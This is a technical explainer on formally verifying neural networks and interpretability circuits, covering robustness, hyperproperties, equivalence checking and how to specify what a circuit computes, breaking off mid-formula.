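# Formal verification of neural network circuits: proving what a circuit computes, beyond local robustness

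## Networks, circuits and proofs about them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended on every input. A trained neural network is also a program, and in principle the same kind of proof can cover it. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces formal verification to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and always returns the factorial. Computer scientists call this property functional correctness, which means that the program computes exactly the mathematical function it is supposed to compute.

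Albarghouthi considers that goal unrealistic for neural networks, because nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly. Most research on verifying networks has aimed at weaker properties, especially local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not alter the network's decision.

The objection is much weaker for small parts of a network. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, looks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that carry out one task. Some of these tasks have exact definitions, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. If a circuit in a language model is supposed to do that, it makes sense to ask for a proof that it always does.

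### Feed-forward networks and linear regions

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

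where z₀ is the input to the whole network and σ is the nonlinear function. In a ReLU network, σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit that applies this function is a neuron. A neuron is active when the number going into its ReLU is positive and inactive otherwise.

A network with two inputs and two neurons will serve as the running example:

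g(x, y) = ReLU(0.98x − y) + ReLU(y), for x and y between 0 and 1.

Its job is to return the larger of its two inputs, at least approximately. The design comes from an identity that Liu and colleagues use, max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. Since y is never negative here, ReLU(y) is the same as y, and a weight of exactly 1 on x would give a perfect maximum function. The weight of 0.98 stands in for the small errors that training tends to leave behind. Three evaluations:

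| x | y | ReLU(0.98x − y) | ReLU(y) | g(x, y) | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.482 | 0.4 | 0.882 | 0.9 |

Now suppose that for some input one knows which neurons are active. Every active ReLU then does nothing and every inactive one outputs zero, so all that remains is multiplication by constants and addition. At (0.5, 0.2) both neurons of g are active, and near that point g(x, y) = (0.98x − y) + y = 0.98x. This formula holds until the input crosses a line on which one of the neurons switches, either y = 0.98x or y = 0. If x and y could take any value, those two lines would cut the plane into four regions, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, with a single linear formula on each. ("Linear" in this literature usually allows a constant term.)

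In deeper networks the boundaries bend. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give an example with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first three neurons switch along straight lines, which divide the plane into seven regions. The fourth neuron takes its input from the other three, so its boundary changes direction wherever it crosses one of their lines. This boundary passes through six of the seven regions and splits each in two, making thirteen in total. With more inputs, the regions are polyhedra (bodies with flat faces), and a ReLU network is still piecewise linear with finitely many pieces.

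Exact proofs are possible because the number of regions is finite, so one could solve a linear problem on each region in turn. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, so *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives 2ⁿ as a simple upper bound on the number of regions. Real networks can have far fewer regions than that and still have far too many to list, because the number grows exponentially with the input dimension and the size of the network. The individual regions are fairly simple by comparison. Gaines and Bi prove that in a fully connected network with d inputs, for almost all settings of the weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, regardless of the network's depth or width.

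### Transformers

Language models are transformers, and their circuits include parts that a plain feed-forward network lacks. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description that follows, and much of the work on circuits uses its vocabulary.

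An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum at each position in the text. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. An MLP is a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

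Each attention head has four matrices, which work in two pairs. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K determine how much weight each position gets. For positions i and j, whose vectors in the stream are xᵢ and xⱼ, the head computes the score (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ), and the softmax function converts the scores for position i into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The value matrix V and the output matrix O determine what the head moves from those positions to position i, where it adds O(Σⱼ AᵢⱼVxⱼ) to the stream. Elhage and colleagues call Q and K the query-key (QK) circuit, and V and O the output-value (OV) circuit.

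They also describe a thought experiment in which one runs a model once, records all the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLP layers or normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from computing the attention weights.

When the attention weights vary with the input, a transformer is not piecewise linear. The query-key score and the weighted sum of values each multiply two quantities that depend on the input, and softmax involves exponentials. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) replaces softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, but still has to deal with the products. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step in many transformers, adds a square root and a division. Exact methods for piecewise-linear networks therefore do not apply directly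 to an ordinary transformer.

### Circuits and patching

Any of these networks can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of numbers between them as edges. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph whose components are hypothesised to drive the model's behaviour on some task. Researchers choose what counts as a component. In studies of transformers, the nodes are typically whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects two nodes when one takes as input what the other has added to the residual stream.

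*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits at a much finer grain, where a node may be a single neuron and an edge is a single nonzero weight. One of its circuits closes strings in Python code. An early MLP layer produces one signal that marks a token as a quotation mark and another that marks its type. A later attention layer uses the first signal in its keys and the second in its values. Later tokens attend to the opening quote by its key and copy its type, so the model predicts the matching closing quote.

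A circuit cannot run on its own because its components take some of their input from components outside it. Patching supplies this missing input by replacing every activation outside the circuit with a chosen value. That value may be zero (zero ablation), the activation's average over some dataset, or its value on a different input. The circuit and the patch together define a function, which researchers can compare with the full network or any other function.

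The choice of patch can greatly change a circuit's output. For example, the first neuron of g can be the circuit, with the second neuron patched. At (0.5, 0.2), the full network returns 0.49. The circuit returns 0.29 if the second neuron is set to zero and 0.79 if it is set to 0.5, its average over the square. Neither patch is obviously right. A standing criticism of zero ablation, which Hadad and colleagues repeat, is that the rest of the network may never have received a zero from the patched neuron during training.

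To find a circuit, researchers usually run the model on a sample of prompts and, at one component or edge after another, replace the activations with those from altered prompts. They discard the parts whose replacement barely changes the output, then score what is left on sampled prompts. This procedure leaves room for different circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied one automated method of this kind to a copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the task fixed, varied how common the tokens were in the training data, and repeated each extraction three times, producing 75 circuits.

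Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but the differences seemed to matter little. Edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core of edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. So a circuit found for a task may be one of many that perform the task about equally well.

Scores can also be misleading. When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing edges of each selected component, not just the edges that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also cite earlier work showing that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs. A proof about a circuit first needs one definite set of edges and one definite patch.

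### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its input and a forbidden condition on its output. The task is to prove that no allowed input produces a forbidden output, or to find an input that does, which is called a counterexample. In a small example from Albarghouthi, the "network" adds 1 to its input, the input can be at most 0.1, and the output must not exceed 1. The property fails, and x = 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives an output of 1.1.

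Liu and colleagues state the same problem positively: whenever x lies in a set X, f(x) lies in a set Y. The forbidden outputs are those outside Y. Verification tools tend to use the negative form. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out the rules of the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification defines what counts as a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists.

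A tool may report that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the tool could not decide. Running the network once on a counterexample confirms the violation, but no single run can confirm that no counterexample exists. When tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. A correct answer of either kind scores 10 points, an "unknown" scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

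A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so the difficulty is in making a sound verifier useful. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) roughly classifies the methods. Many sound but incomplete ones compute bounds on the values in each layer and propagate them through the network. Methods presented as both sound and complete often translate the whole problem into constraints for a general-purpose solver. When the network and both conditions are piecewise linear, an exact answer is always possible in principle, but a complete verifier must still report "unknown" if it reaches a time limit first.

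An "unknown" from an incomplete verifier is weak evidence about the network, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose to rule out an output that the network never gives.

People usually evaluate networks by running them on a test set and counting the mistakes. A perfect score proves the property only for the inputs in the test set. A continuous domain contains infinitely many others, and Albarghouthi points out that even the images a computer can represent near any given image are far too many to run. A larger sample is more likely to reveal a common failure, but it helps much less with a failure confined to a very small part of the domain. A deliberate search, by an attacker or a verifier, may still find such a failure.

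The contrast disappears if the domain is a short finite list. The smallest model in Somani's work has 128 possible inputs for each of its two tasks, so running a circuit on all 128 shows its output for every possible input. This can't be done for g, whose domain is a square of real numbers. The table above is a test set with three entries and a largest error of 0.018. A proof would have to set an acceptable error and cover every other point in the square.

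## Local robustness and the wider properties it leaves unproved

Most proofs about neural networks cover a much smaller domain than the unit square of the running example: the neighbourhood of a single input. They usually concern classifiers, networks that give each of several classes a score and choose the class with the highest one. For a fixed input x₀ and a radius ε, a classifier f is locally robust at x₀ if

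for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

The double bars stand for a distance, usually the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any one coordinate. For an image, the L∞ neighbourhood contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Researchers call the neighbourhood a ball, although under this distance it is a box.

Only x varies in the formula, while x₀ and its class are known in advance. As Boetius and Leue explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), the fixed input serves as a reference point, so running the network once on any other x shows whether that x is a counterexample. The property can be stated without defining what a cat looks like. Albarghouthi's objection to proving functional correctness was that it would need such a definition. The small region also makes verification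 easier, because fewer neurons tend to switch between active and inactive inside it.

These advantages have let local methods reach large networks. In *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025) ran experiments on 8,870 network-property pairs from the verification competition. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has about 13 million activation units.

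### Variants within one ball

Standard local robustness depends only on whether the predicted class changes. Afzal and colleagues also consider confidence, the softmax value of the chosen class. One of their networks labels a photograph a ship with 96% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 16/255 can produce an image that the network still labels a ship, but with 22% confidence. Standard robustness allows this. In another example, a perturbation changes the label from "horse" to "deer", but the confidence is only 24% for "deer" and 20% for "horse". Standard robustness counts this as a failure, just as it would if the confidence for "deer" were close to 100%.

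Afzal and colleagues therefore define several variants of local robustness. Relaxed robustness ignores wrong classes below a confidence threshold. Strong robustness also requires the original class to keep a minimum confidence, and smoothness limits how far its confidence may move in either direction. A fourth variant, top-k robustness, comes from earlier work and requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same. To check any of these, they add a few layers to the end of the network that reduce the condition to a bound on one output number. An existing verifier can then check that bound without code changes.

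Softmax contains exponentials, so the method replaces confidence with the lead of the highest score over the second highest. If the lead is less than δ = −ln(100/τ − 1), the confidence is below τ%. For a threshold of 80%, δ is about 1.39. A lead of at least δ does not guarantee that the confidence reaches τ%. With ten classes, a lead of 1.39 guarantees a confidence of only 31%. A proof of relaxed robustness is therefore sound, but a reported counterexample may have a confidence below the threshold. The richer conditions can also be harder to check. Timeouts rose from about 13% of cases for standard robustness to 32% for top-k robustness.

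All of this concerns one ball around one image, and covering a whole domain with such balls is infeasible beyond a few dimensions. With ε = 0.05, each ball is a box with sides of 0.1, so 100 of them cover the unit square, but covering the domain of greyscale images with 784 pixels would take 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) add in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that robustness in the neighbourhoods one has checked does not imply robustness in any others.

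### Robustness is not correctness

Suppose a classifier has to decide which number is larger in a pair (x, y) from the unit square. If it always answers "x", it is locally robust at every input, for every ε, but wrong on half of the square. A network meant to compute max(x, y) that always returns 0 is just as stable, but it is correct only when both inputs are zero.

A classifier can also be correct without being robust. Suppose a classifier uses x as its score for "x is larger" and y as its score for "y is larger", so it never makes a mistake. With ε = 0.05, the ball around the input (0.52, 0.48) contains (0.48, 0.52), where the right answer is the opposite one, so the classifier has to change its answer inside the ball. The same happens at every input where x and y differ by less than 2ε, and these inputs make up 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the square. If a verifier reports a counterexample to robustness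 at one of them, the classifier has still made no error.

For photographs, local robustness is closer to correctness. If a network labels x₀ correctly, and every image in the ball should get the same label, then local robustness implies correctness inside the ball. Assuming that the correct label stays the same is reasonable when ε is a barely visible change in each pixel. It is much less reasonable for circuits with exact tasks, where the right output may depend on a small difference in the input.

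### Rules for whole regions

The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, already went beyond local robustness, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks take five numbers that describe the encounter and return scores for five possible advisories, using six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. According to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), the benchmark consists of ten properties that constrain the inputs in terms of what they represent, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the "intruder") and its velocity. One property covers encounters in which the intruder is far away and much slower, and limits one of the scores.

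Such a rule can cover a large region, even one that contains no known example. But someone has to write the rule, which is feasible when the inputs are distances and speeds and much harder when they are pixels.

A rule of this kind usually allows many outputs. In the running example, one could require g(x, y) to be at least 0.49 whenever x is at least 0.5. The network g satisfies this rule, and so does a network that always returns 1. More rules would exclude more wrong functions, but many functions can still satisfy all the rules if the rules allow a range of outputs.

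### Properties that compare several runs

Some requirements cannot be checked by looking at one run at a time. If a loan model gives an applicant a score of 0.6, this does not tell anyone whether a higher income would have lowered the score. One also needs the output for the higher income. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs a hyperproperty. The main examples for neural networks are these, where each condition has to hold for all inputs in the domain:

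| Property | Condition | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising input i, with the other inputs fixed, never lowers the output | 2 |
| Lipschitz continuity | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for a given constant K | 2 |
| Dependency fairness | Inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same class | One for each value of the attribute |
| Global robustness | If ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, the outputs differ by at most δ | 2 |
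| Equivalence | f₁(x) and f₂(x) differ by at most δ | 1 of each network |

The last row relates two different networks, so it is not a hyperproperty of either one, but the method for checking it is much the same. Lipschitz continuity is stronger than global robustness, because a network with Lipschitz constant K satisfies the global robustness condition for every ε, with δ = Kε.

Some of these properties are weaker than their names suggest. Boetius and Leue themselves consider dependency fairness too simple, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network, which is well known not to ensure fairness in practice.

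### The product network

Ordinary verifiers accept one network, one set of inputs and one condition on the output. A product network turns a hyperproperty, which compares several runs of a network, into a problem of that form. It contains one copy of the original network for each run, so running the product once performs all the runs.

Boetius and Leue give a general recipe that uses two auxiliary networks. The first maps a point in a simple box to the tuple of inputs that the property compares, and each input goes to its own copy of the original network. The second takes all the inputs and outputs and returns one number, which is non-negative exactly when the required condition holds. The auxiliary networks are built by hand rather than trained, so that they express exactly which inputs are compared and what condition must hold. Together with the copies of the original, they form a product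 network. It follows almost immediately that the original network has the hyperproperty if and only if the product network returns a non-negative number everywhere in the box.

As an example, let the property be that g never decreases when x increases. The box contains all triples (a, b, y) with entries between 0 and 1. The first auxiliary network has to put a and b in order, and a single neuron, r = ReLU(a − b), is enough:

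- the larger number is b + r;
- the smaller number is a − r.

One copy of g receives (a − r, y) and the other receives (b + r, y). The second auxiliary network subtracts the first result from the second:

s(a, b, y) = g(b + r, y) − g(a − r, y).

The query is now whether s ≥ 0 for every triple in the box. For example, at a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and y = 0.5, r is 0.5 and the two copies of g receive (0.3, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5). They return 0.5 and 0.784, so s = 0.284. The product has five ReLU neurons, two in each copy and one in front.

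Here the proof is easy to do by hand. The input x enters g only through ReLU(0.98x − y), where its weight is positive. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so g never decreases when x increases.

For monotonicity in x, the value of y has to be the same in both copies. The monotonicity example in Boetius and Leue orders the chosen input but lets all the other inputs differ between the two runs, so read literally it is far too strict. The pair (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0) would be a counterexample for g, since x rises while the output falls from 0.9 to 0.196, and the exact maximum function would fail in the same way. Requiring the other inputs to be equal fixes the specification, but the example shows that a verifier can only prove the property as written.

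This construction makes verification harder. Two copies of a network with n neurons have 2n neurons, so the simple upper bound on the combinations of active and inactive neurons grows from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. Bounding the two copies of g separately also gives loose results. It shows that each output lies between 0 and 1, and therefore only that s lies between −1 and 1, which is too wide a range to prove the property even though it is true. To narrow the range, a verifier has to use the fact that the copies share their weights and part of their input.

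Boetius and Leue note that the tools of 2017 could not verify global robustness. They cite later work on robustness and fairness as evidence that such proofs had become feasible, but report no experiments of their own.

### Global robustness and decision boundaries

No useful classifier on a connected domain can satisfy the obvious global version of local robustness, which lets x₀ vary as well and requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. Any two inputs in the domain can be joined by a chain of steps shorter than ε. The class cannot change at any step, so the classifier must give every input the same class.

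A workable definition must therefore allow exceptions near decision boundaries, where the class changes. The condition in the table above does this by limiting how much the scores can change, whether or not the class does. Another definition, which Boetius and Leue also express in their framework, gives the classifier an extra class for inputs where it is not robust.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use a confidence threshold κ:

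for all x, x′: if x and x′ are within ε and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

The idea is that a good classifier should have low confidence near a boundary, so the condition no longer applies there. The method for checking the condition builds a product network, replaces softmax with a piecewise-linear approximation whose error can be bounded, and passes the result to Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise-linear networks. The networks tested had at most 50 neurons and worked on tables of personal data.

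One network classified people in the German Credit dataset as good or bad credit risks. Marabou found counterexamples to the robustness property for thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property for thresholds above 0.75. The same method can check fairness by comparing two inputs that differ in the sensitive attribute and are close in everything else, instead of two inputs within ε of each other. The credit model satisfied the fairness property for both gender and age at a threshold of 0.5.

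A model trained on COMPAS data, which cover defendants' risk of reoffending, did much worse. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, the verifier found a counterexample even at a confidence threshold of 0.99. The proof succeeded only at 0.999, after almost three hours. Athavale and colleagues ran the network on the counterexample and found that its actual confidence was 0.969. The model is therefore fair in this sense above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and the range in between is undecided. The uncertainty comes from the approximation of softmax, which adds an error of about 0.171 for three classes that does not arise with two.

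Athavale and colleagues point out that a network whose confidence never exceeds the threshold satisfies the property vacuously. A constant classifier also satisfies it. These cases matter for some of their strongest results, in which three of the four models were robust for all tested thresholds above 0.5, at input distances of up to 1. If the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every pair of inputs is within a distance of 1. The property can then hold only if the classifier gives the same class everywhere or never exceeds the threshold. To judge whether such a proof is good news, one would want to know how many inputs of each class lie above the threshold.

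The 2024 definition places the confidence requirement on only one of the two inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a symmetric version that counts a change of class as a violation only when the network is confident about both. This suits a system that passes low-confidence cases to a person.

They show the difference with a classifier of one number x, whose two class scores are x and 0. Its confidence reaches 75% at x = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and at x = −ln 3 ≈ −1.1. With ε = 1.5, the symmetric property holds because confident inputs from different classes are at least about 2.2 apart. The original property fails because 1.1 and −0.4 are within 1.5 of each other but belong to different classes, and the network is confident about 1.1.

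Their tool, TwoSafe, also handles larger networks. One has 500 ReLU neurons and recognises human activities from 561 sensor features, and the proofs cover its whole normalised input space. For perturbations of up to 0.001, on inputs ranging from −1 to 1, TwoSafe proved the original property at a confidence of 0.6 in less than two seconds. At 0.01 and a confidence of 0.9, it timed out on the original property after two hours but proved the symmetric one in eleven seconds. When the confidence threshold dropped to 0.6, it found a counterexample to the symmetric property. These results are much stronger than those of 2024, though a change of 0.01 is still only half a percent of each input's range.

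### Finding the smallest safe threshold

Proving that a network is robust above one confidence threshold doesn't show whether a lower threshold would also work. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the lowest threshold that works. They measure confidence in a class as its raw score minus the highest raw score of any other class, which avoids softmax. For a given class and type of perturbation, the minimal globally robust bound is the smallest δ such that no allowed perturbation changes the class of any input whose confidence in that class is at least δ.

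For the exact comparison of two numbers, the scores are x and y, so the lead is |x − y|. Perturbing each number by up to ε can reduce the lead by at most 2ε. Apart from ties, the minimal globally robust bound is 2ε. Local robustness counted 19% of the square as failures, whereas the new definition describes the same behaviour as a boundary zone of known width.

For real networks, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen encode two copies of the classifier, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input, as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their tool, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper bounds on δ. An input that a perturbation pushes into another class gives a lower bound, and the solver establishes an upper bound by proving that no perturbation can change the class of an input whose lead is above that bound. If the solver runs out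 of time, the interval between the two bounds still contains δ.

The VHAGaR experiments used small image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons, and perturbations that included changes in brightness, rotations and black squares covering part of the image. With a limit of three hours, the average gap between VHAGaR's bounds on δ was 1.9. Marabou, extended with a binary search over δ, left an average gap of 154.7. One experiment examined when a black square of 3 × 3 pixels in the middle of a handwritten digit could cause a classifier to classify a 2 as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact bound, while Marabou's gap was 86.6.

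Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the bound from 70,000 dataset images. VHAGaR's lower bound was on average 9.2 times higher, so adversarial perturbations existed for inputs classified much more confidently than the vulnerable ones found in the dataset. Some of these inputs may not look like digits, because the proof covers every arrangement of pixels, including noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would prefer to restrict the domain to meaningful images, but there is generally no formal description of them. The bound therefore holds for real images but may be stricter than necessary for them.

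Other work uses the word "global" for much smaller domains. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the version that limits the change in the output. Its method tracks the difference between corresponding neurons in two runs and splits the problem by the sign of that difference. Of 817 problems, an earlier tool proved 115 and the new method proved another 204. For the image networks, both inputs have to lie in a small box around a given image. On two of the image datasets, the box extends by at most 12/256 of the pixel range in each direction. Unlike local robustness proofs, these proofs compare all pairs of inputs in the box, but they leave nearly all of the input space uncovered. The ACAS Xu proofs by Athavale and colleagues have a similar limit, since one of the five inputs varies only between 0.6 and 0.68.

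### Equivalence of two networks

Equivalence checking compares the outputs of two networks on the same inputs. Engineers often compress a network by removing weights or storing them with fewer digits, and want to know that its behaviour has not changed much. Strict equivalence requires both networks to return the same output for every input in the domain. More practical versions allow the outputs to differ by up to δ or require only the same class.

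The simplest encoding joins the two networks and subtracts their outputs. *SimCert* (2026), which verifies compressed networks, calls this naive and instead propagates bounds through both networks together. Since compression changes each weight only slightly, corresponding neurons have similar values, and a verifier can use this to get tighter bounds on the difference.

Athavale and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square. They compare it with an exact copy of itself, so the true difference is zero. The second neuron can be active or inactive in this domain, and a linear approximation of it has an error of up to 0.5 in either direction. A verifier that treats the errors in the two copies as unrelated can prove only that the outputs differ by at most 1. A method that tracks the difference between the copies starts from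 zero at the input, adds nothing at any layer, and so proves that the outputs are equal. VeryDiff, a tool that Teuber and colleagues published in 2025 and that TwoSafe extends, works this way. The advantage is much smaller for some properties than for others.

For large models, equivalence often means that two software implementations compute the same thing. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) considers implementations of a model in different frameworks. Engineers usually test these by comparing numerical outputs with those of a trusted version, but such tests give only empirical evidence, and harmless numerical differences can make the results hard to interpret. Several recent systems instead try to prove that two graphs of operations are equivalent by rewriting them with rules that preserve their meaning. The 2026 work discovers such rules during verification. Such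 a proof can expose a programming error in one implementation, but it does not show what the model has learned.

An equivalence proof shows that a network is correct only if the network it is compared with is known to compute the right function, and so serves as a reference program. Otherwise, both networks could make the same mistakes.

### Which function does the network compute?

Suppose a network meant to return the larger of two numbers has a sign error and returns the smaller one. The function it computes, min(x, y), never decreases when x or y increases. If each input changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most ε, so the function is Lipschitz continuous with K = 1 and globally robust with δ = ε. The intended function, max(x, y), has the same properties, and a verifier could prove them all for the faulty network. The verifier could also prove that a compressed copy is equivalent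 to the faulty original.

In the classifier version, swapping the scores for "x is larger" and "y is larger" also leaves the minimal globally robust bound at 2ε, even though the answer is then wrong at every input where x and y differ. A region rule such as "the output is at least 0.49 whenever x is at least 0.5" would catch the faulty min network, because the rule encodes part of the intended answer. It would still accept the network that always returns 1, and none of these properties is enough to prove that the network computes the maximum.

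## What a functional specification of a circuit has to state

To exclude wrong functions like these, a specification has to fix the output for every input in the domain, at least up to a small error. For the running example, it reads

for all x and y between 0 and 1: |g(x, y) − max(x, y)| ≤ 0.05.

The network that returns the smaller number violates this at (1, 0), where it returns 0 instead of 1, and the network that always returns 1 violates it at (0, 0).

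A claim that a circuit inside a larger model computes P has to specify the domain, the reference program P, the outputs to compare, the tolerance and the patching. When the circuit is the whole network, there is nothing to patch. Somani treats the domain, the choice of outputs and the patching as parts of the claim.

### The parts of the claim

**Domain.** The specification of g is true on the unit square, where the largest error is 0.02, at x = 1 and y at most 0.98. The error grows with x, so the same specification is false on the square from 0 to 3, where g(3, 0) is 2.94, an error of 0.06. The error is much larger if y can be negative, because the design relies on ReLU(y) being equal to y. For example, g(0.5, −1) is 1.49, but the larger input is 0.5.

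Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, give more realistic examples. They had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language task descriptions, with no training, and proved 12 of the networks exact on stated domains. One network computes shortest paths in a graph. It is exact for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer. Another gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. For an impossible date, it returns some weekday without warning.

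**Reference program.** The first version of the weekday network had a 4 instead of a 5, so every answer was off by one day. It would still have satisfied the rule that consecutive dates fall on consecutive weekdays, but comparing it with a program that computes the right weekday exposes the error.

The program P must return an answer for every input in the domain. If P gives the closing quotation mark for a text, it also needs an answer for text with no open quotation, unless the domain excludes such text. Different programs can agree on the whole domain. If each prompt contains exactly one quotation mark, "copy the first quotation mark" and "copy the most recent one" always give the same answer. A proof that the circuit agrees with one of these programs also proves that it agrees with the other, and does not show which steps the circuit follows.

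A specification has to state which outputs it covers. Somani's specifications cover the logits of only a few candidate tokens. For quote closing, the circuit's answer is whichever of the two closing marks has the higher logit. If the logits are 2 for the correct mark, 1 for the other mark and 5 for the letter "a", the circuit satisfies the specification, even though "a" would be its top prediction over the whole vocabulary.

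Comparing all the logits is stricter than comparing only the top token. If each logit is within ε of a reference value, and the highest reference value exceeds the others by more than 2ε, the circuit must choose the same token as the reference. The converse is false, since two sets of logits can differ greatly and still have the same top token. The stricter comparison may also reject harmless differences, such as adding 10 to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

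**Tolerance.** The specification of g would be false if its tolerance were 0.01 instead of 0.05, with (1, 0.5) as a counterexample. A tolerance of 1 would make it nearly useless, because even a network that always returns 0 would satisfy it. The meaning of a tolerance also depends on the domain. One of the networks in *Spec2Weights* computes income tax to within $1.90 for incomes up to $2 million. For five other tax schedules, the error is at most $0.11, but that bound covers only whole-dollar incomes.

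**Patching.** Let the circuit be the first neuron of g, with the second neuron set to zero. The circuit then returns ReLU(0.98x − y), which approximates the maximum poorly. At (0, 1), for example, it returns 0 instead of 1. But it is always within 0.02 of ReLU(x − y), the amount by which x exceeds y. If the second neuron is instead set to its average, 0.5, every output rises by 0.5 and the 0.02 bound no longer holds. If it is set to its value on some other input, the output depends on two inputs, and the specification must state whether agreement has to hold for every choice of the other input, for one fixed choice, or on average.

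### Three strengths of claim

Let C be the function that the circuit and its patch compute together, and let D be the domain. The strongest claim is exact agreement:

for all x in D: C(x) = P(x).

Agreement within a tolerance ε is weaker:

for all x in D: |C(x) − P(x)| ≤ ε.

If there are several outputs, the bars stand for the largest difference in any of them. The weakest of the three claims requires agreement only on a fraction ρ of inputs:

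Pr[ |C(x) − P(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ ρ, where x is drawn from a stated distribution on D.

When the output is a token, the condition in the brackets becomes C(x) = P(x).

Exact agreement does not hold for g, because g returns slightly too little whenever x is larger than y, which is half of the square. Agreement within 0.05 holds everywhere, and agreement within 0.01 holds on 63% of the square if all points are equally likely. That percentage depends on the distribution of inputs, and would be 100% if y were always the larger number and 0% if x were always 1 and y always below 0.98.

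A fraction also doesn't specify which prompts fail. Agreement on at least 99% of 1,280 prompts allows up to 12 failures, which could be on the prompts that matter most. The accuracy bounds that researchers have proved for small transformers are claims about such fractions.

Such a claim can still be fully proved. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, consider Gaussian-distributed inputs. Their method divides the input space into boxes and uses a sound verifier to find boxes where the property holds throughout and boxes where it fails throughout. The total probability of the first group is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds, and 1 minus the total probability of the second group is an upper bound. The method keeps splitting the undecided boxes until little probability remains in them.

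Sampling gives something that looks similar but is weaker. If C and P disagreed on more than a fraction 1 − R of the domain, the chance that n random inputs would all miss the disagreement would be less than Rⁿ. To be confident at level ψ that they agree on at least a fraction R, one therefore needs

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln(R)

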